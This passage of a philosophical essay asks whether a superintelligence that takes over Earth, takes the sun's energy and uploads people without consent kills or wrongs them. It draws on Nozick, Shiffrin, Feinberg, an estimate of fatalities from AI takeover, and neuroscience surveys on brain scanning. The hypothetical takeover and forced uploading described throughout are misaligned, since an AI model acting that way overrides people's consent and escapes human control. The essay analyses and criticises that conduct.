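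Nozick's other main answer concerns who gets the gains from a trade. Suppose you would sell your farm for as little as 10 units of money and a buyer would pay up to 1,000. A voluntary sale could happen at any price in between, and Nozick says nobody has an acceptable theory of which price is fair. If the buyer may seize the farm and pay only full compensation, the price is always 10 and the buyer keeps the other 990. A superintelligence that takes everything and gives people just enough computing power to keep them content has done the same on a much larger scale, because people who knew what their agreement was worth might have asked for a few galaxies.

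The superintelligence can't take all the sunlight without freezing people, and people own their bodies even though nobody owns the sun.

Nozick does allow some boundary crossings without prior consent, when asking first is impossible or very expensive for some reason other than the victim's refusal. This exception would be of almost no use to a superintelligence, which could probably ask eight billion people for their consent within hours.

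### Shiffrin's falling gold

The idea of full compensation puts harm and benefit on one scale, so enough benefit cancels out a harm. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin rejects this. A class handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, sets out her argument using a man named Wealthy, who wants to give away money but can do so only by dropping gold bricks from a hot-air balloon. One brick breaks the arm of a man named Unlucky, who gets to keep it. Shiffrin thinks Unlucky can still demand damages, even if he is better off overall.

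By contrast, someone who breaks a drowning swimmer's arm while pulling her out of the water owes her nothing. According to Shiffrin, this is because the rescuer harms the swimmer to prevent a greater harm, whereas Wealthy harms Unlucky to give him a benefit. Similarly, you may burn a man's arm without his consent to save his face from burning, but it is much less clear that you may do so to make his face staggeringly attractive.

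The gold case has weaknesses. A brick dropped from a balloon could kill someone, so our disapproval of Wealthy may be mostly disapproval of that risk. We may also judge the cases differently because the swimmer would obviously have agreed to her rescue, while Unlucky might not have agreed to the gold. Shiffrin replies that harms and benefits would still differ even if both people were equally likely to agree. This claim is harder to judge because it is difficult to imagine the two cases with everything else equal.

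A machine that uploads healthy people to make them cleverer and happier resembles Wealthy. A defender could reply that it also saves them from ageing, which would have killed nearly all of them within a century, so it is more like the swimmer's rescuer. This reply has some force, but there is time to discuss uploading with a healthy forty-year-old, unlike a drowning swimmer, and doctors don't normally operate on competent adults who refuse, even to save their lives.

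Shiffrin describes a harm as a condition that creates a serious conflict between a person's will and their circumstances. On this account, putting someone in a simulation harms them if they wanted to stay on Earth, however pleasant the simulation is, but not if they had always hoped to be uploaded. A superintelligence could also end the conflict by altering the person's will, though Shiffrin presumably would not accept that as a way to remove the harm.

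### Feinberg's cabin

Even when an emergency justifies crossing someone's boundary, the person who crosses it may owe something afterwards. Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, imagines a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks a window to get into a locked cabin, stays for three days, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. The hiker is clearly justified, but still owes the owner for the damage and the food. Feinberg takes this to show that the owner's right was still in force. If the emergency had suspended it, the hiker might pay out of sympathy but wouldn't owe anything. Using the philosopher Judith Thomson's distinction, he says the hiker infringes the owner's right but doesn't violate it, because violating a right means infringing it wrongly.

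Feinberg applies the distinction to killing with one of Thomson's examples. A murderous attacker drives a tank at you with a child tied to the front, and you can save yourself only by blowing up the tank. You may fire, and you owe nothing for the attacker's death, but you have a strong obligation to make amends in some way to the child's parents.

A machine that had to take the sun's energy to stop another AI from killing everyone would be in the hiker's position. It might be justified in uploading people without asking, but it would then owe them compensation, and comfortable surroundings might not be enough if it could later rebuild Earth and give them bodies. A machine that simply wants the planet for its own projects is more like a hiker who doesn't need shelter and breaks into the cabin for profit.

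The uploads would also have trouble enforcing their rights against the superintelligence. Feinberg describes the right to life as a claim against everybody who might kill you or fail to save you, and also a claim on the state to enforce it. After a takeover, the only authority left to enforce the uploads' rights would be the superintelligence itself, which would be running them on its own computers.

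### A rescuer who made the danger

The swimmer's rescuer and the hiker are both responding to dangers they didn't create. A machine that scans people before freezing them also prevents a greater harm, but it is a harm the machine itself has decided to cause. Life as an upload is far better than freezing unscanned, but compared with staying on a warm Earth, people lose their bodies, their homes and their control over the future.

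Nozick notices a version of this problem when he defines compensation. He asks whether, if someone's position was already getting worse, we should compare the outcome with where they were or with where they were heading. He leaves this unanswered, but his remarks on protection rackets help. A shopkeeper who pays racketeers not to burn down his shop does better than one who refuses and loses it, but no better than if the racketeers had left him alone, so they have sold him nothing. Likewise, people who accept a machine's offer of escape from its own plans do no better than if it had left them alone.

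This judgement is about the machine's actions as a whole, and it is not a reason against scanning people once the cold is certain. An arsonist who can still rescue the family from the house he set on fire should do so. But he can't charge them for the rescue, and if he breaks someone's arm on the way out, he can't excuse the injury by saying that burning would have been worse.

It also matters who does the scanning. Suppose a weaker AI, which has no part in the takeover and can't prevent it, scans everybody just before the cold arrives. The scans and the uploads' later lives might be the same, yet the weaker AI would be a rescuer in the ordinary sense. The original machine's scanning is objectionable mostly because that machine is responsible for the emergency.

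A defender might add that if this machine hadn't taken Earth, a worse one would have. Nozick considers a similar point about blackmail, since a victim may be lucky that a greedier blackmailer didn't find the secret first, but he decides that such complications aren't worth the effort. They are worth it here, because the machine's reason for taking Earth matters. A machine that does so to stop a murderous rival is protecting people. If it merely arrives first and does what it always meant to do, people are lucky that the rival was late, but that doesn't excuse the machine, just as a burglar isn't excused by learning that an armed burglar was on his way.

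### Agreement under the machine's own threat

The superintelligence could ask people before it acts. If they chose the scan over the cold, Pummer would call that contrastive consent at best, but the informed choice of almost all humanity may seem to count for more. A patient with gangrene has no good options either, and her consent to an amputation is valid.

The surgeon, however, didn't give her gangrene. A terrible alternative doesn't invalidate consent by itself, but it does when the person asking for consent is responsible for the alternative and has no right to impose it. Nozick thinks your neighbour may charge you for not putting up an ugly building on his own land, provided that he really wants to build it and didn't invent the plan to get money out of you. The machine really does want the sun. But Nozick also says that a racketeer who would enjoy the violence can't charge for holding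 back, because the violence is forbidden anyway. So wanting the sun helps the machine's case only if it was already entitled to take the sun and let people freeze.

People also need to know what they are agreeing to. According to Nozick, you use people as means if they would refuse to deal with you if they knew what you would use them for, even if you pay them well. Somebody who agrees to a scan hasn't agreed to let the superintelligence sell copies of it. A superintelligence might also be able to talk almost anyone into almost anything, so even enthusiastic agreement would be hard to interpret. One practical test of consent is whether people who refuse can stay where they are.

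### Refusal

Feinberg distinguishes discretionary rights, which people may use or waive, from mandatory rights, which they must exercise. A child's right to education is mandatory because the child also has a duty to go to school. If the right to life is mandatory too, everyone has a duty to stay alive, and one could argue that a machine that scanned people against their will was helping them fulfil that duty. Feinberg thinks mandatory rights are reasonable enough for children but demeaning for adults.

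*Harm to Self*, quoted in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, says that a person's life belongs to them and nobody else, so they must be the one to decide what to do with it where this doesn't directly involve other people's interests. If that is right, someone may choose to die on Earth rather than live as an upload.

If the right to life includes the option of waiving it, forced preservation could infringe that right while keeping everyone alive. An upload would lose part of the right if the machine restarted them from a backup each time they tried to die.

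### What people would agree to on reflection

Doctors can't ask unconscious patients for consent, so they treat them on the assumption that they would agree. A superintelligence can ask people, but it may think its own prediction is more reliable than their answer. It might expect, possibly correctly, that most people who refuse are confused about personal identity and would be glad of the scan after a few years of thought.

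Being glad afterwards isn't as good as having given permission. Nozick describes full compensation as barely enough to make a person say afterwards that they are glad about what was done to them. So if the uploads are glad, the machine may have fully compensated them, but it may also have kept nearly all the gains. The machine also controls the conditions under which they reflect, and could make regret unlikely by changing their world or their minds.

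In 2023, Greenblatt didn't count preserving and later reviving people as killing them. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a 2025 Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt guesses that about half of the people now alive would die in expectation if misaligned AIs took over. These deaths include people uploaded without consent, unless they would be fine with it on reflection. They also include people whom an AI makes extremely different without their informed consent, for example by rewiring their brains to approve of the change. The table compares these judgements with the survival view and with ordinary ideas about wrongdoing.

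| What the AI does | Death, by Greenblatt's definition? | Death, on the survival view? | Wrong to the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads someone who freely asked for it | No | No | No |
| Uploads someone without asking, and they are fine with it on reflection | No | No | Probably |
| Uploads someone without asking, and they object on reflection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uploads someone without asking, and they object only because it treats them badly afterwards | Yes | No | Yes |
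| Rewires someone to approve of it | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |

On the survival view, people who object to their treatment as uploads are still alive, so Greenblatt's definition is wrong to count them as dead. On the copy view, it is wrong to count people who were fine with the scan as survivors, because the scan killed them too. The definition comes closer to identifying who was wronged, but it leaves out people who don't mind in the end. The AI should have asked them first, and it violated their rights by acting without their consent, even if they later approve.

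The definition is a sensible way to count very bad outcomes. It lets people decide, on reflection, whether being uploaded is as bad as death for them, and most people who hold the copy view will decide that it is. It would mislead only readers who concluded that half of humanity would stop existing, or that the AI had done nothing wrong to the other half. Greenblatt warns that some outcomes that don't count as death could be just as bad or worse.

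### Children and others who can't consent

Babies and some people with advanced dementia can't form an opinion about being scanned, so guardians have to decide for them. Courts sometimes order a blood transfusion for a child whose parents refuse it on religious grounds. If the cold is certain to kill those who stay, similar reasoning favours scanning a child whose parents have chosen to stay. If the superintelligence let simulated children grow up, the child would grow up without their parents.

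Feinberg's tolerance of paternalism towards children doesn't extend to what the machine has done. A guardian may choose the best available option for a child, but that doesn't entitle anyone to remove the others first. The loss of choice is also greater for a child than for an adult. An adult could have formed a view about living on Earth before the scan, whereas a four-year-old would have had decades to decide and can now never choose to stay.

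For somebody with dementia, earlier wishes may be a better guide. A man who said all his life that he wanted to die at home and be buried beside his wife has given fairly clear evidence of his wishes, even if he can't repeat them now.

### Whether rights should give way

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, may object that if Earth will soon be too cold to survive, anyone who refuses preservation on other people's behalf leaves them worse off, and their rights will be no use to them once they are dead. A campaigner who disabled the scanners to protect consent would have helped nobody. This objection is correct, at least for people who haven't refused preservation themselves. Defenders of rights can accept it, because their main complaint is that the superintelligence took the sunlight.

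It is harder to explain why a right should stop a machine from uploading people purely for their own good, when nothing else threatens them and they really will be happier. Nozick's main argument for side-constraints is that people lead separate lives, so a person we sacrifice for others gets no greater good in return. This argument helps less here, because a person who gains a thousand happy years as an upload does get a greater good. Nozick himself says that his argument needs further steps to rule out paternalistic aggression.

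The separateness of persons therefore counts against taking Earth to make room for new people. The case against uploading someone for their own benefit depends more on Feinberg's idea that a life belongs to the person living it. Anyone unconvinced by that idea will think happy survivors have little reason to complain.

Others think people have rights that give way when enough is at stake. Nozick leaves open whether people may violate side-constraints to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". If possible people count towards the threshold in the same way as people in danger, the right gives no protection against a machine with plans on the scale of Moravec's 10³⁰ stored people. Even if killing one person were justified only by saving a thousand, 10³⁰ would be about 10¹⁷ times the number needed to justify killing eight billion, let alone uploading them.

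Shiffrin holds that people who are never conceived suffer no harm. Her view, like person-affecting views, gives a reason not to count their absence as a disaster. It could then be permissible to override rights to prevent real disasters, such as an attack by a rival AI, but not to carry out every plan for creating more people. If a machine had to upload people against their will to prevent such a disaster, the cabin case suggests that it would owe them something afterwards, and it could begin by giving them control of the hardware they run on.

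## What brain science and surveys say about surviving a scan

Chalmers and Olson could agree about everything a scanner records and still disagree about whether the scanned person survives. But the survival view also depends on whether a brain scan would contain a person's memories, skills and habits, which neuroscientists can study. If it wouldn't, the upload would not be the same person even on the psychological theories, and a superintelligence with eight billion scans in storage would have saved nobody. No experiment bears on whether an accurate upload is the same person, so researchers have surveyed philosophers and the public.

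### Where the brain keeps its memories

A scan captures a brain at one instant, so it can hold long-term memories only if they depend on the brain's lasting structure and not on continuous activity. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reviews good evidence that they depend on structure. Patients like Hayworth's man with the aneurysm keep their memories through an operation that stops their brain activity. In animals, drugs that stop cells from making new proteins disrupt a memory if they are given during training or shortly after, but don't affect recall if they are given six or more days later.

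It is much less clear which structures matter. The leading candidates are synapses, the junctions where neurons signal to each other. Many synapses sit on tiny projections called spines. The spines on some mature neurons disappear in the cold and return in the same places when the neurons warm up, so something else in the tissue presumably preserves their locations. A machine that let everyone freeze and then recorded only the visible synapses might miss that information.

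In 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues emailed about 4,100 neuroscientists. Some specialized in the physical basis of memory, and the rest had contributed to a computational neuroscience conference. The researchers received 312 replies, 230 of them complete.

| What the neuroscientists considered | Result |
|---|---|
| Long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths | 70.5% agreed |
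| Someone with advanced enough science could read at least one specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain, molecules included | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| An ideally preserved brain would retain enough information to decode some long-term memories | Median probability 41% |
| A structural map, plus activity recordings from other animals of the species, would be enough for an emulation with the original's memories | Median probability 40% |
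| A structural map, plus recordings from the same animal, would be enough | Median probability 62% |

Few respondents gave an estimate near the 41% median. Estimates clustered around 75%, from a group who thought decoding likely, and around 10%, from a group who thought it unlikely. Respondents tended to expect others to share their estimate. Memory specialists were more doubtful than other respondents, with a median of 30% against 50%, but only 33 specialists replied and the difference could be due to chance.

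Many respondents evidently thought that the brain could store a memory in its wiring without anyone being able to read it from the wiring alone. When asked what else a reader might need, 46.5% chose measurements of changing activity, and 43% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states. Oddly, the estimates for decoding some memories and for building a full emulation are almost the same, although an emulation would need far more information. Some people may have been reporting a general attitude to the idea, and one described an answer as "wild speculation" in the comments.

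Response rates were low, at 12.1% for the specialists and 7.3% for the conference group. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so uploading enthusiasts had no more reason to reply than sceptics. One of the three authors works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in preservation, but the results are not especially favourable to it.

The median respondent gave even odds of a human emulation by 2125, but that forecast is about human laboratories, and a superintelligence would presumably need much less time. The estimates of what is possible in principle matter more here, and they assume excellent preservation. Brains deteriorate once blood stops flowing, and cells and synapses may be lost. The robots in *AI 2027* scan people who are already dead, so their scans would probably be worse than the ones the neuroscientists had in mind. The jump from 40%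 to 62% also suggests that a superintelligence trying to save people should record their brain activity for a while before taking their brains apart.

### The largest maps so far

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with a count of the synapses between each pair. Researchers make one by cutting a brain into extremely thin slices, imaging them with an electron microscope and tracing the neurons from slice to slice. Software does most of the tracing now, but people still have to check it.

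In 2026, a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a complete diagram of an adult fruit fly's central nervous system (AZoLifeSciences, *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections*, 2026). A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord followed in September. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. It has 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*.

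The work is less advanced for vertebrates. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes a draft map of a six-day-old zebrafish with about 140,000 neurons. The researchers also recorded the same fish's brain activity while it was behaving, so they can compare the wiring with what the neurons did. Checking the draft will take about 35 person-years. Princeton University (2025) announced a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain with more than half a billion connections, also from an animal whose brain activity researchers had recorded. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, which also mentions a map of a tiny piece of human brain published in 2024.

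The counts for the worm, mouse and human below come from the State of Brain Emulation Report's *Research Report* (2025).

| Animal | Neurons in the brain or nervous system | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a worm | About 300 | Complete |
| Zebrafish, six days old | About 140,000 | Whole-brain draft |
| Fruit fly, adult male | 166,700 | Complete, with nerve cord |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About one part in 500 |
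| Human | About 86 billion | A tiny fragment |

A human brain has roughly half a million times as many neurons as the male fly's. Mapping that many more neurons is largely a matter of money and labour. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that mapping a neuron cost about $16,000 in 1986 and projects a cost near $1 by 2030. Even at that price, mapping a human brain would cost something like $100 billion. A machine able to enclose the sun could afford to map everybody's brain. A harder question is whether such a map would contain enough information for the person to survive the scan.

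### What a simulated fly can do

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a fly's behaviour follows from its wiring. They turned the connectome of an adult female into a network of 172,433 simulated neurons, all with the same properties. Each neuron adds up its inputs, which leak away over a few thousandths of a second, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The strength of a connection is 0.275 millivolts times its number of synapses, and its sign depends on whether the sending neuron probably excites or inhibits its targets. The researchers took these values from an earlier model and didn't adjust them.

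The researchers first stimulated 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew. Seven behaved as expected, including one in which the taste of sugar makes the fly extend its mouthparts and a bitter taste suppresses the movement. Then they connected the network to a simulated body and released 20 simulated flies, each with different starting conditions, into nine walled arenas containing 32 sources of odour. The flies reached 95% of the sources. When they shuffled the connections, keeping the number and sign of each neuron's connections the same, the flies reached 18%.

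That is impressive for a network nobody had trained, but the researchers wrote the steering rule themselves. The rule turns the fly according to the difference in smell between left and right, and the network supplies only how attractive the smell is. The experiment therefore shows that the wiring encodes attraction to a smell, but not that it computes which way to turn.

The simulated flies could also learn in a limited way. When the researchers paired an odour with a punishment signal that weakened certain synapses, all 20 flies stopped approaching it. But punishment without the odour had almost the same effect. In a living fly, 5% to 10% of the neurons that store smell memories respond to a given odour, while in the simulation about two-thirds of them fired with or without an odour. The learning became specific to the odour only after the researchers cut the strength of one class of synapse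 to 15% of its original value.

The model has no electrical synapses, which pass current directly from cell to cell and don't appear in the connectome. It also lacks spontaneous activity and the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. One important neuron excites its targets in the model but inhibits them in real flies, because software predicted the wrong transmitter for it. Correcting that error did not bring activity down to a normal level. In another pathway, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump couldn't drive the leg muscle until the researchers added the missing electrical connection by hand.

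A superintelligence could record more than this kind of map does, including electrical synapses, individual molecules and the properties of each cell. Most of the neuroscientists in the 2024 survey thought that reading a memory would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. The simulated fly's failures are therefore evidence that a wiring map is not enough, but they don't show that every possible scan would fall short.

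Successful fly simulations are also weaker evidence for human preservation than they look. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that fly brains are very alike and that their wiring drives much of what flies do, while learning shapes more of what the mammalian cortex does. A simulation that finds food has recovered something flies have in common, but a scan meant to save a person would have to recover what is unique to that person. At the end of 2025, Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, was still helping to run a contest with a $100,000 grand prize for the first true decoding of a non-trivial memory from static brain data.

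Lifelike behaviour is poor evidence that a copied brain is producing it when another part of the system has been trained to behave that way. Mineault wrote in response to videos of "fly brains" playing computer games. The creator of one video said that the system had been trained heavily on a single song and barely used its vision. In other projects, the trained program attached to the connectome is so flexible that the connectome hardly matters. Mineault concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Minnick and colleagues describe a case in which other researchers connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body through a program trained to imitate real flies, and the body walked like a fly.

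### How philosophers answered

*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. One question was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*). Of those who answered it, 27.5% accepted or leaned towards survival, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards death, and 18.4% gave some other answer (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers, 2023).

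"Replaced" could mean replacing the brain layer by layer, as with Moravec's patient, or slicing it up and starting a program afterwards. Weber would say that the patient probably survives the first procedure and dies in the second. A philosopher who thinks that computers can't be conscious would answer "death", and so would one who thinks that the upload would be conscious but a different person. The 54.2% who answered "death" therefore include people who disagree about whether an upload would be conscious.

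Answers about teletransportation, as in Parfit's story about Mars, help a little to separate these doubts, because the traveller's new brain is living tissue and the answers don't depend on whether a computer can be conscious. Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers whether the traveller survives in their 2009 survey, which had 931 respondents. According to figures quoted at Christ and Pop Culture, 36.2% chose survival, 31.1% death and 32.7% another answer.

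So philosophers were fairly evenly divided about whether a person rebuilt in flesh would survive, and much more pessimistic about one rebuilt in software. Doubts about machine consciousness probably explain some of the difference. But the comparison is rough, because the surveys were eleven years apart and used different samples, and far more people avoided choosing a side in 2009. Even a perfect comparison would show only why philosophers hold their opinions, not whether they are right. Most of them have presumably thought less about uploading than Chalmers or Olson, who have read the opposing arguments and still disagree.

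### What the public thinks of uploading

Psychologists have mostly asked whether people find uploading morally acceptable. Kaj_Sotala (2018), in *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*, summarised four studies by Laakasuo and colleagues with 952 participants in total. People who valued purity and who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned uploading more strongly. So did older people, while people familiar with science fiction were more approving. The researchers ruled out several other explanations, including personality and differences in how rationally people think. They also found that people who were more anxious about death judged uploading more favourably.

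A later University of Helsinki study, reported in Neuroscience News' *Machiavellianism Predicts Approval of Mind Upload Technology*, found that people who scored high on callousness and manipulativeness were more likely to approve of mind uploading. Utilitarian moral attitudes partly accounted for the link.

None of these traits has much to do with whether an upload is the same person. Someone can find the procedure revolting but believe that the patient survives it, or find it an acceptable choice for an adult but believe that the patient dies. If fear of death makes people approve of uploading, their approval partly reflects how much they want it to work.

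*Our futures in mind uploading* (Thornton, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham, examined what people would want from uploading and what worried them about it. The research included repeated interviews with the same people over several years and a storytelling website called Afterlives, where participants explored a future that could turn out well or badly. Thornton reports 128 participants, a reasonable number for learning how people think about an unfamiliar idea, but too small and probably too self-selected a sample to estimate how many people in a country would upload.

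The participants imagined uploading when their bodies were dying. They saw continued contact with loved ones as the main benefit, and worried that the technology would widen the gap between the privileged and everyone else. A journal article from the project, by Thornton, Lang and colleagues, has the same title as the thesis.

A superintelligence might conclude from these studies that people welcome uploading when they are dying anyway and get to choose, but no study of voluntary uploading can measure consent to forced uploading. A healthy woman who says she would upload on her deathbed has not agreed to be scanned now so that a machine can use the sunlight. She may also expect her husband and children to stay on Earth and talk to her after she uploads.

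### Asking the upload

Uploading somebody and asking them whether they survived may not end the dispute. Suppose a woman lies down in a scanner, and an hour later her upload says that she remembers closing her eyes, feels exactly like herself and is delighted that it worked. Her family would find this very hard to doubt.

But an accurate upload would say the same thing if the copy view were true. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues define an emulation as having behaviour that nobody could distinguish from the original's, and behaviour includes speech. If the woman would have said "it's still me" on waking from an ordinary sleep, her emulation would say it too, whether or not it is her.

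The point can be put in terms of probability. Let *S* be the claim that the woman survived and *T* the upload's statement that she did. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives

P(*S* | *T*) / P(not *S* | *T*) = [P(*T* | *S*) / P(*T* | not *S*)] × [P(*S*) / P(not *S*)].

If the upload is equally likely to make the statement whether or not she survived, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that she survived should still think so after talking to her upload. Eight billion uploads saying the same thing wouldn't change the odds either, since all of them would say it in both cases.

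DigiDave would claim to be Dave just as sincerely if BioDave were still in the room. Uploads would also tend to keep the philosophical views of the people they came from. An upload of Moravec would presumably say that the procedure had worked, while an upload of Olson might remember writing that nobody can survive it and conclude that it wasn't Olson.

An upload's testimony is more useful for checking whether the scan was accurate. If the woman hid a ring and told nobody where, and her upload can say where it is, the scan has captured at least that memory. Enough such tests could settle much of what the neuroscientists disagree about. The tests would have to be hard to pass by guessing, because a superintelligence could fill the gaps in a bad scan with convincing inventions, much as the trained program made a worm's wiring walk like a fly. They would also have to happen before the takeover,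 while the ring was still where she hid it and she was alive to be compared with her upload.

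## Whether a stored scan keeps a person alive, and how much harm remains

Suppose a machine makes a perfect scan of the woman who hid the ring, destroying her brain in the process, and stores the file without running it. Nothing in the file is thinking or feeling, but it contains everything needed to start an upload that knows where the ring is. Someone who holds the survival view believes she would wake up if the machine ran the file, but still has to explain what has become of her in the meantime. She may be dead because her life has stopped, she may be in something like suspended animation, or she may not exist now but might exist again.

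### Lives that stop and start

A tardigrade, a tiny eight-legged animal, can dry out until it no longer metabolises, then become active again when it gets wet. Gilmore, in *What it is to die*, finds that writers have classed such organisms as alive, as dead and as neither, and argues for neither. On this account, living is something an organism does, like breathing or digesting, and dying is losing the ability to do it. A dried tardigrade isn't living but hasn't lost that ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) makes a case for calling frozen embryos alive, because they keep their capacity for life while they aren't using it. DeGrazia (2021), in *Notes to The Definition of Death*, thinks a person frozen in suspended animation would seem "neither alive nor dead".

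In all these cases, the body is still there. The tardigrade needs only water, whereas the woman has no brain left, and the machine would have to provide a computer and start a program on it. Gilmore also describes a frozen bacterium whose chromosome breaks into pieces. Advanced nanotechnology could probably repair the bacterium, but Gilmore thinks it is dead because it would decompose if somebody merely thawed it. If an organism can be dead even though somebody could repair it, the possibility of making an upload doesn't show that the woman is alive.

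Supporters of psychological theories will answer that she was never just an organism. For them, suspended animation describes an upload well if it was running yesterday and is now paused. It fits a new scan less well, because the mental life that stopped was in a brain that no longer exists. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, use the same coma comparison as Chalmers, but a coma patient's brain still exists throughout the coma.

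### Merkle's criterion

The missing body matters much less by the standard of information-theoretic death, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed. In *Information-Theoretic Death*, Merkle counts a person as dead only if nobody could recover, even in principle, the structures that encode memory and personality. He compares the patient to a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window onto concrete. The computer stops working, but the data are still on the disk, and with enough effort somebody could repair the machine with its memory intact. A heart attack followed by cremation kills someone by this standard, but a heart attack alone probably doesn't for at least several hours.

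Merkle reasons that a mind depends on a particular brain, which is a physical object, and that enough bits can describe any physical object of limited size. A digital description could therefore capture a mind as an MP3 file captures a piece of music. If so, the woman isn't dead, since her scan contains everything Merkle wants to recover. But the fallen computer still has its own disk. If a technician copied the disk to a new computer and melted the old one, the data would be safe, but few people would say the technician had repaired the old computer. Merkle's argument supports the claim that a scan could describe the woman completely, and people who hold the copy view can accept that claim.

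The words "in principle" also make the criterion very generous. Turchin and Chernyakov list hypothetical ways to recover a mind after the complete destruction of the brain, including one that would compute the past from the present, assuming the universe never loses information. If that could work, then by Merkle's criterion nobody has ever died, including people who were cremated. Merkle accepts that new physics, such as some kinds of time travel, might change what counts as unrecoverable.

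The criterion is more useful as a guide to what is worth keeping. Merkle writes that the moral obligation to look after somebody ends when we call them dead. A machine that held the only scan of a person who might be revived would have a reason to keep it, even if it called her dead.

### Whether "irreversible" means "cannot" or "will not"

Most legal definitions of death require the loss of vital functions to be irreversible. In *Cryonics, Survival, and the Irreversibility of Death*, Buben and Stokes (2024) describe the case of Benjamin Schreiber, an Iowa prisoner whom doctors resuscitated in 2015. He later argued in court that he had died and so had completed his life sentence. The court decided that he was clearly not dead. By the same reasoning, if the woman could come back from the archive, she isn't dead now. But "could" may mean that it is physically possible to bring her back, or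 that somebody will actually do it.

Hospitals face a version of this problem with organ donors. After doctors withdraw life support and the donor's heart stops, surgeons usually wait five minutes to be sure circulation won't return by itself. Doctors might still be able to restore it, but nobody will try because that would go against the decision to let the patient die, so they declare the patient dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* describes this as replacing irreversibility with permanence, which requires only that the lost functions won't return. Critics reply that this explains when doctors may declare death, not when it happens.

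If permanence is enough for death, whether the woman is dead now depends on whether the machine will ever run her scan, even ten thousand years from now. Buben and Stokes find it absurd that whether somebody is dead today should depend on future technology. Here it would also depend on whether the machine stays interested enough in history to run her. If death instead requires that revival be impossible in principle, nobody in the memory bank is dead while the files remain readable, even if the machine has sealed the bank and will never open it.

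Gilmore gives a good reason to doubt that permanent inactivity is enough for death. In Gilmore's example, a dried organism lies undamaged on a ledge while a huge rock falls towards it. Nothing can save the organism, so it will never be active again, but it doesn't die until the rock lands.

Buben and Stokes also report the philosopher David Hershenov's suggestion to drop irreversibility from the definition of death, so that people can die and later live again. This is probably the least awkward way to describe the archive. The woman died when the machine took her brain apart, and if the survival view is right, she may come back.

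### Existing, stopping and existing again

If a person ceases to exist when she dies, bringing her back would leave a gap in her existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on death describes an imaginary device that chops a person into atoms, stores them and later puts them back as they were. It is doubtful that the person who comes out would be the one who went in. But even if it is the same person, the article concludes that nobody exists while the atoms are in storage. The case for saying that a person exists while archived is weaker still, because an archive doesn't keep her atoms.

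Corabi and Schneider think material things can't have such gaps. But Merricks (2001), in *How to Live Forever without Saving your Soul*, imagines a time machine that makes you vanish and reappear later, and points out that we easily understand the story. The hard part is explaining what makes the person who reappears the same person who vanished. Merricks cites a suggestion that John Locke based personal identity on psychology partly so that people could live again after death even if they had no souls. Psychological theories may therefore have allowed for gaps from the start.

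Their problem with duplicates is nearly as old. In the 1720s, the theologian Jonathan Edwards, then a college student, objected that God could annihilate him and create two beings with all his ideas, one happy and the other in torment. Edwards saw no reason to fear what such a being would suffer.

In *The Metaphysical Problem of Intermittent Existence and the Possibility of Resurrection* (2003), Hershenov argues that a human organism, too, could cease to exist, perhaps through cremation, and later live again. If he is right, people whose bodies a machine rebuilt could survive, but on a biological theory of personal identity, people it recreated as software would not.

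In *Uploads, Faxes, and You* (2021), Goldwater argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, so that a person could have many instances, as a book has many copies. On that view, the woman might exist in storage as a novel exists while nobody is reading it, but she wouldn't be living any of her life.

### What people lose if nobody runs them

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because everything good or bad lies in sensation and the dead have none. His argument would also apply to people in an archive, who would feel nothing either. A common reply is the deprivation account, on which death is bad for someone when it makes their life as a whole worse than it would otherwise have been. Someone can be worse off in this way without feeling the loss, as when an anaesthetic makes them sleep through a joyous occasion.

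In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Hilda dies painlessly at 25. She would otherwise have had 25 good years followed by five bad ones, so her death is bad for her overall. Now suppose that a machine instead painlessly scans her at 25, destroying her body, and the scan is never run. She misses the same 30 years and has the same experiences as if she had died, even if we call her suspended or alive. If she wanted a record of herself to last, the scan fulfills that wish, but a good biography might have benefited her nearly as much.

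The archive gives her a chance that cremation wouldn't. If the survival view is right, a long delay needn't make that chance worth much less, because she wouldn't notice the wait. She might even lose less than somebody who wakes from a thirty-year coma to find that her children have grown up without her, because the machine could wake her whole family together if it had stored them all.

### An estimate of the remaining harm

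How much harm preservation prevents therefore depends mostly on whether people get their lives back. A rough calculation needs four inputs:

- *s*, the chance that a faithful upload is the same person;
- *f*, the chance that the scan is faithful;
- *r*, the chance that the machine ever runs a faithful scan;
- *v*, the value of the later life to that person, relative to the life they lost.

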